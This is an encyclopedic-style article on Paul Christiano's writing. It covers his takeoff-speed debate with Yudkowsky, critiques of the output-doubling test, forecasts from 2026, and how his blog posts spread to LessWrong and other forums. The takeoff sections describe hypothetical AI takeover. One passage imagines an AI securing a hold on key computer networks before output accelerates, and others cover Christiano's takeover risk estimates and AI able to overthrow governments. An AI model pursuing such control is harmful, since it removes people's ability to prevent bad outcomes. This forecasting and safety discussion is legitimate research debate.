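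Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much regulation would limit growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that getting permission to sell a vaccine took years, even though designing one already took only a day. He didn't see how AI could double world output while it was still illegal to build houses in many places. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, and he thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any such disaster.

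The two had trouble finding a bet because both expected steady growth, and although Yudkowsky expected the end of the world to follow, their predictions would not differ early enough to settle a bet. Eventually they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave AI a slightly higher chance than Christiano did of winning gold there by 2025, and Alexander wrote that if it happened, people should move slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

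The debate also moved some opinions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's version of a slow takeoff fell about four points to 69%. In a small survey where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky, the median rose from 5 to 7. Alexander judged that Christiano was still ahead overall.

### Output as a measure of takeoff

Many people adopted Christiano's doubling test, including some who disagreed with his forecast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes the most important case against it, arguing that AI could bring about a point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome, well before world output accelerates. For instance, an AI system might gain a secure hold on important computer networks while most businesses were still working out how to use its predecessors, so anyone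 watching output for a warning would get it too late.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test can also give a strange answer when AI improves steadily. Suppose AI accounts for 0.2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output rises by about 5% in the first year, 20% in the second and 145% in the third. Output has then doubled within one year without first doubling over four years, so the test counts the takeoff as fast, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

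Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, suggests looking at physical technology instead. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all of their scientists' intellectual work. This is closer than output to what people care about, but harder to measure. She suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI now expect human-level systems very soon, followed by a very slow transformation of the physical world.

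### The forecast in 2026

Neither doubling has happened, so the test is still undecided. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but output would take about 16 years to double at that rate, and Christiano's definition concerns world output. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would also expect ordinary growth at this stage.

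Economic growth can stay ordinary for a long time while AI advances quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, and they link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% more reasonable, because new abilities take a long time to raise output. If they are right and nothing else intervenes, there will be no four-year doubling of output before the late 2030s.

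Christiano expects something much more abrupt. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. This is separate from his earlier one-in-three estimate for a fast takeoff. He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

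His main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, the same process he had described to Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Christiano saw "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research and their models from theft. Otherwise, he fears, a company that noticed its AI going wrong could not risk slowing down, because a rival might have stolen the same system.

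As Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Christiano stressed that the timing is highly uncertain. Other forecasters also disagree widely. In a debate later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

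If Christiano's shortest timeline came true, the takeoff might well count as fast by his test. Suppose superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled during 2028. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. If it grew about 3% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow about 83% in 2027 alone. An AI takeover could also come before output had accelerated at all, in which case the doubling test would have given no warning.

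## How the posts reached LessWrong and other forums

Christiano's essays spread to other sites mostly as cross-posts and linkposts. A cross-post republishes the full text on a second site. A linkpost is a forum entry that links to a text hosted elsewhere, sometimes with a summary, and has a thread for comments on it.

### The short version of "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano's 2018 LessWrong post *Arguments about fast takeoff* reuses a short piece he had written on Facebook and links to his essay "Takeoff speeds" instead of reproducing it in full. The post is also on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research whose posts appear on LessWrong too.

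The short version keeps the doubling test, the claim that a worse AI will come first and matter almost as much, and the answer about chimpanzees. It reduces seven other arguments for a fast takeoff to a single sentence, with a reply of a few words to each. One is that scaling up a trained model will cause a sudden jump. Christiano replies only that someone will train a worse model first, and omits the essay's reasoning about what investors would have paid six months earlier. He also leaves out his one-in-three estimate for a fast takeoff and the argument that a slow takeoff brings change sooner.

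Shortening the doubling test made it slightly less clear. Christiano wrote that the economy would double over "some 4 year interval" before doubling over any one-year interval. A LessWrong reader at first thought this was true by definition, because if an economy never shrinks and doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment. The test is only informative if the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts. The essay makes this clearer by specifying a complete four-year interval.

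LessWrong's moderators chose the linkpost for promotion. The moderator who announced this offered to copy the whole text of such posts to LessWrong in future, so that more people would read the full arguments.

The essay got much less attention on the Effective Altruism Forum. An account called "Crosspost" linked to it there on 2 March 2018, along with AI Impacts' work on the same subject. The entry has 4 points from readers' votes and no comments, according to the forum's page on Christiano.

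### Full copies

"Integrity for consequentialists" did far better on the same forum. Christiano posted the full text there on 14 November 2016, with a note at the top saying it came from The Sideways View, and it has 186 points and 18 comments. It probably helped that readers could argue with it without leaving the site, and the subject also suited a forum full of people trying to act on consequentialist reasoning. Six years later, he listed under this copy how his views had changed, and a reader asked what had made him more hesitant about retaliation.

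By 2020, software was copying at least some posts to LessWrong. "Moral public goods" and "Hedonic asymmetries" both appeared on the blog on 26 January 2020, and their LessWrong copies open with "Automatically crossposted". They are the earliest posts known to carry that line, but the automatic copying could have started earlier.

*Can I automatically cross-post to LW via RSS*, a question thread on LessWrong, explains how the site could automatically copy posts from any source with an RSS feed, a list of new posts that other programs can fetch. Authors could not turn the copying on themselves because LessWrong's staff worried about abuse, but the staff would set it up for anyone who asked. The staff could also limit the copying to posts with a particular tag, and most authors who used the service chose this. Christiano may have done the same, which would have let him choose which posts to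 send. Without that limit, everything he published on the blog would have gone to LessWrong.

### Reading lists, audio and the wiki

Richard Ngo also gathered some of Christiano's posts in a reading list, which he published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2020. The list is part of a larger series, and Ngo left out any post he had already placed elsewhere in the series. It is therefore a selection on general altruistic topics rather than an index of either blog, and it doesn't include "Takeoff speeds". The list has 23 points and no comments, so it seems to have served as a set of links, not a place for discussion.

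The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into audio with text-to-speech software, made its recordings from the forum copies. In the recording of "Moral public goods", a synthetic voice says that Christiano published the post on LessWrong and then reads "Automatically crossposted" as if it were the first sentence of the essay. The recording of "Arguments about fast takeoff" contains only the short version. Listeners hear that a link has a more substantive discussion, but the recording leaves out the web address.

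Christiano's posts on alignment, from his AI Control blog, form a section of the wiki that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share, under his page introducing the blog. This keeps the series together and makes it useful for reference. The Sideways View essays appeared on the forums one at a time, as new posts, each with its own votes and comments. A reader who finds one on LessWrong gets a good discussion but little sense of what else is on the blog.

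### Which posts went where

| Post | On the blog | Elsewhere | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Integrity for consequentialists" | November 2016 | Effective Altruism Forum | Full copy, apparently by hand |
| "Takeoff speeds" | February 2018 | LessWrong, Alignment Forum, Effective Altruism Forum | Linkposts under two other titles |
| "Hedonic asymmetries" | January 2020 | LessWrong | Automatic full copy |
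| "Moral public goods" | January 2020 | LessWrong | Automatic full copy |
| "Demand offsetting" | March 2021 | LessWrong, apparently also the Alignment Forum | Copy without the automatic line |

AI posts tended to go to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and posts about doing good to the Effective Altruism Forum, though Christiano doesn't seem to have followed a rule. The Effective Altruism Forum also has a linkpost, dated 15 May 2014, to "Machine intelligence and capital accumulation" on his previous blog, Rational Altruist.

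But there are large exceptions. "Moral public goods" is about charity, taxes and foreign aid, and would have suited the Effective Altruism Forum at least as well as LessWrong. It appeared on LessWrong because the blog's feed went there. "Demand offsetting" is about eggs and animal welfare, yet the Nonlinear Library labels its recording as coming from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Either the label is wrong or the post did appear there.

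### What readers added

The LessWrong thread on "Arguments about fast takeoff" improved the argument in several places. One reader restated it in terms of the trade-offs AI developers face, such as between how general a system is and how fast it runs. The reader argued that the range of available trade-offs probably widens gradually, so sudden improvements on every count at once should be rare. Christiano agreed that this was his position. Another reader drew a graph of the two kinds of takeoff. One person later thought the post deserved recognition more for this graph than for Christiano's text. Another considered his arguments the key part but called the graph the best summary of how their own view had changed.

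The idea that a slow takeoff is safer also drew an objection. In a fast takeoff, a well-behaved AI only needs to be capable enough to stop people from building a dangerous one. In a slow takeoff, well-behaved systems may have to stay safe while keeping up with dangerous superhuman competitors that already exist. Christiano accepted that neither case is strictly easier. He added that a collection of plans that each work in one simple scenario will probably do badly in the real world, which is messier than any of those scenarios.

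He was also willing to post evidence against his own position. When a reader raised the gap between ordinary people and John von Neumann, Christiano looked up half-marathon times to see how much human abilities vary. He estimated that a runner four standard deviations above average is about 50% faster, then checked how long each 50% increase in the land speed record had taken. The increases took around eight years each, less than he expected. If computing improves ten times as fast as vehicles do, AI might go from ordinary human ability to von Neumann's level in under a year. He then said the analogy no longer seemed very good to him, now that it appeared to undermine his point, but he left it in.

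Readers disagreed about how persuasive the post was. Several came to see a gradual takeoff as more likely, mainly because of the passage on chimpanzees. One who already knew Christiano's view became less convinced of it, having expected a post that took this much effort to make a stronger case. Christiano replied that people who know his views should become less convinced about half the time when they hear his arguments. When LessWrong users later reviewed older posts, one described the arguments as among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety in recent years. Another praised the post but opposed including it in the list of best posts, because it came from the middle of a conversation and newcomers would struggle to follow it. This complaint is fair for the short version, which defines very little.

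The discussion under Christiano's "Moral public goods" was more critical. One reader objected that real nobles got their money by taking it from peasants, so the remedy would be to stop the taking rather than tax the proceeds. Another granted that the example refuted David Friedman's claim about private charity, but doubted that any real society is like it. A third said that what Christiano called consequentialism was total utilitarianism, in which everyone's welfare counts equally. This last objection is right, since a consequentialist can care about some people more than others.

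The most useful comment was a formula for the highest tax that the nobles would prefer to no tax at all:

highest acceptable tax = 1 − (peasants' total income ÷ nobles' total income)

In the original example, the peasants earn a tenth as much as the nobles in total, which gives Christiano's 90%. Under the formula, the argument fails completely if the nobles earn no more in total than the peasants, because the nobles then want no tax, however rich each of them is. This would happen, for example, if each noble earned a billion times as much as a peasant but there were a billion peasants for every noble.

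The reader who objected that countries don't coordinate on aid had written that they had never heard of any attempt to do so. After the discussion in the thread, they added a note saying they had forgotten the World Bank and hadn't known about the 0.7% target.

### Several versions to cite

Republication also scattered discussion of "Takeoff speeds" across at least the LessWrong thread and the 2021 debate, which are about different texts. In the debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano worked from the blog version, and Yudkowsky's comments follow its section headings. The LessWrong linkpost, "Arguments about fast takeoff", lacks those headings and some of the claims he attacks.

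The posts are harder to cite when their titles differ. "Takeoff speeds" is the essay itself, while "Arguments about fast takeoff" and the Effective Altruism Forum's "AI impacts and Paul Christiano on takeoff speeds" lead to it. The choice of version matters much less for a full copy such as "Moral public goods", although a link to LessWrong also leads to the objections. It is usually best to cite the blog for Christiano's argument and the forum for his replies to critics.

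### Activity since 2020

The blog was still active in autumn 2020, when *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano, 2020) proposed a norm for funding public goods that is meant to be efficient and hard to exploit. People who follow the norm should not end up worse off when others who ignore it join their community.

The latest post with a known date is from 21 March 2021. The date is in the post's web address, which appears in *Egg offsets*, a plan by the prediction-market company Manifold Markets to carry out the post's proposal. The address contains the words "robust egg offsetting", while the forum copy is titled "Demand offsetting". Christiano had been avoiding factory-farmed eggs, which is a nuisance because they are in pastries, pasta and ice cream. He suggested that humane farms sell some of their eggs as ordinary ones and sell the credit for them separately. A person could then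 eat whatever they liked and pay for a humane egg to replace a factory-farmed one somewhere else.

Manifold Markets thought relabelling good eggs as regular ones would be the hardest part to negotiate, and considered buying humane eggs in shops at first. A LessWrong reader doubted the market could get started, because few people would buy an unfamiliar certificate. Farmers would then keep selling their eggs at a premium in the usual way, and certificates would stay scarce and expensive. Certificates of impact, which Christiano had proposed in 2014, face the same difficulty.

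No later post can be dated, but Christiano has not announced that the blog is closed, and an undated or uncatalogued post could be more recent. He began to publish more of his work directly on the forums. He announced the founding of ARC on the Alignment Forum on 26 April 2021, five weeks after the egg post. In October 2023 he posted "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation" on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it has 191 points. It discusses AI companies' commitments to match their safeguards to what their models can do, and whether governments should regulate instead. He could easily have published an essay like this on The Sideways View a few years earlier.

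*Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, shows why Christiano might prefer a forum for some purposes. The post partly advertises for a chief of staff and someone to automate ARC's research, and likely applicants read the Alignment Forum. He also wrote that existing safety methods have a 20% to 30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the comments, he clarified that the other 70% to 80% of cases would not necessarily be easy, because people could still fail to apply methods that work. He plans to write more about ARC's approach over the coming months.
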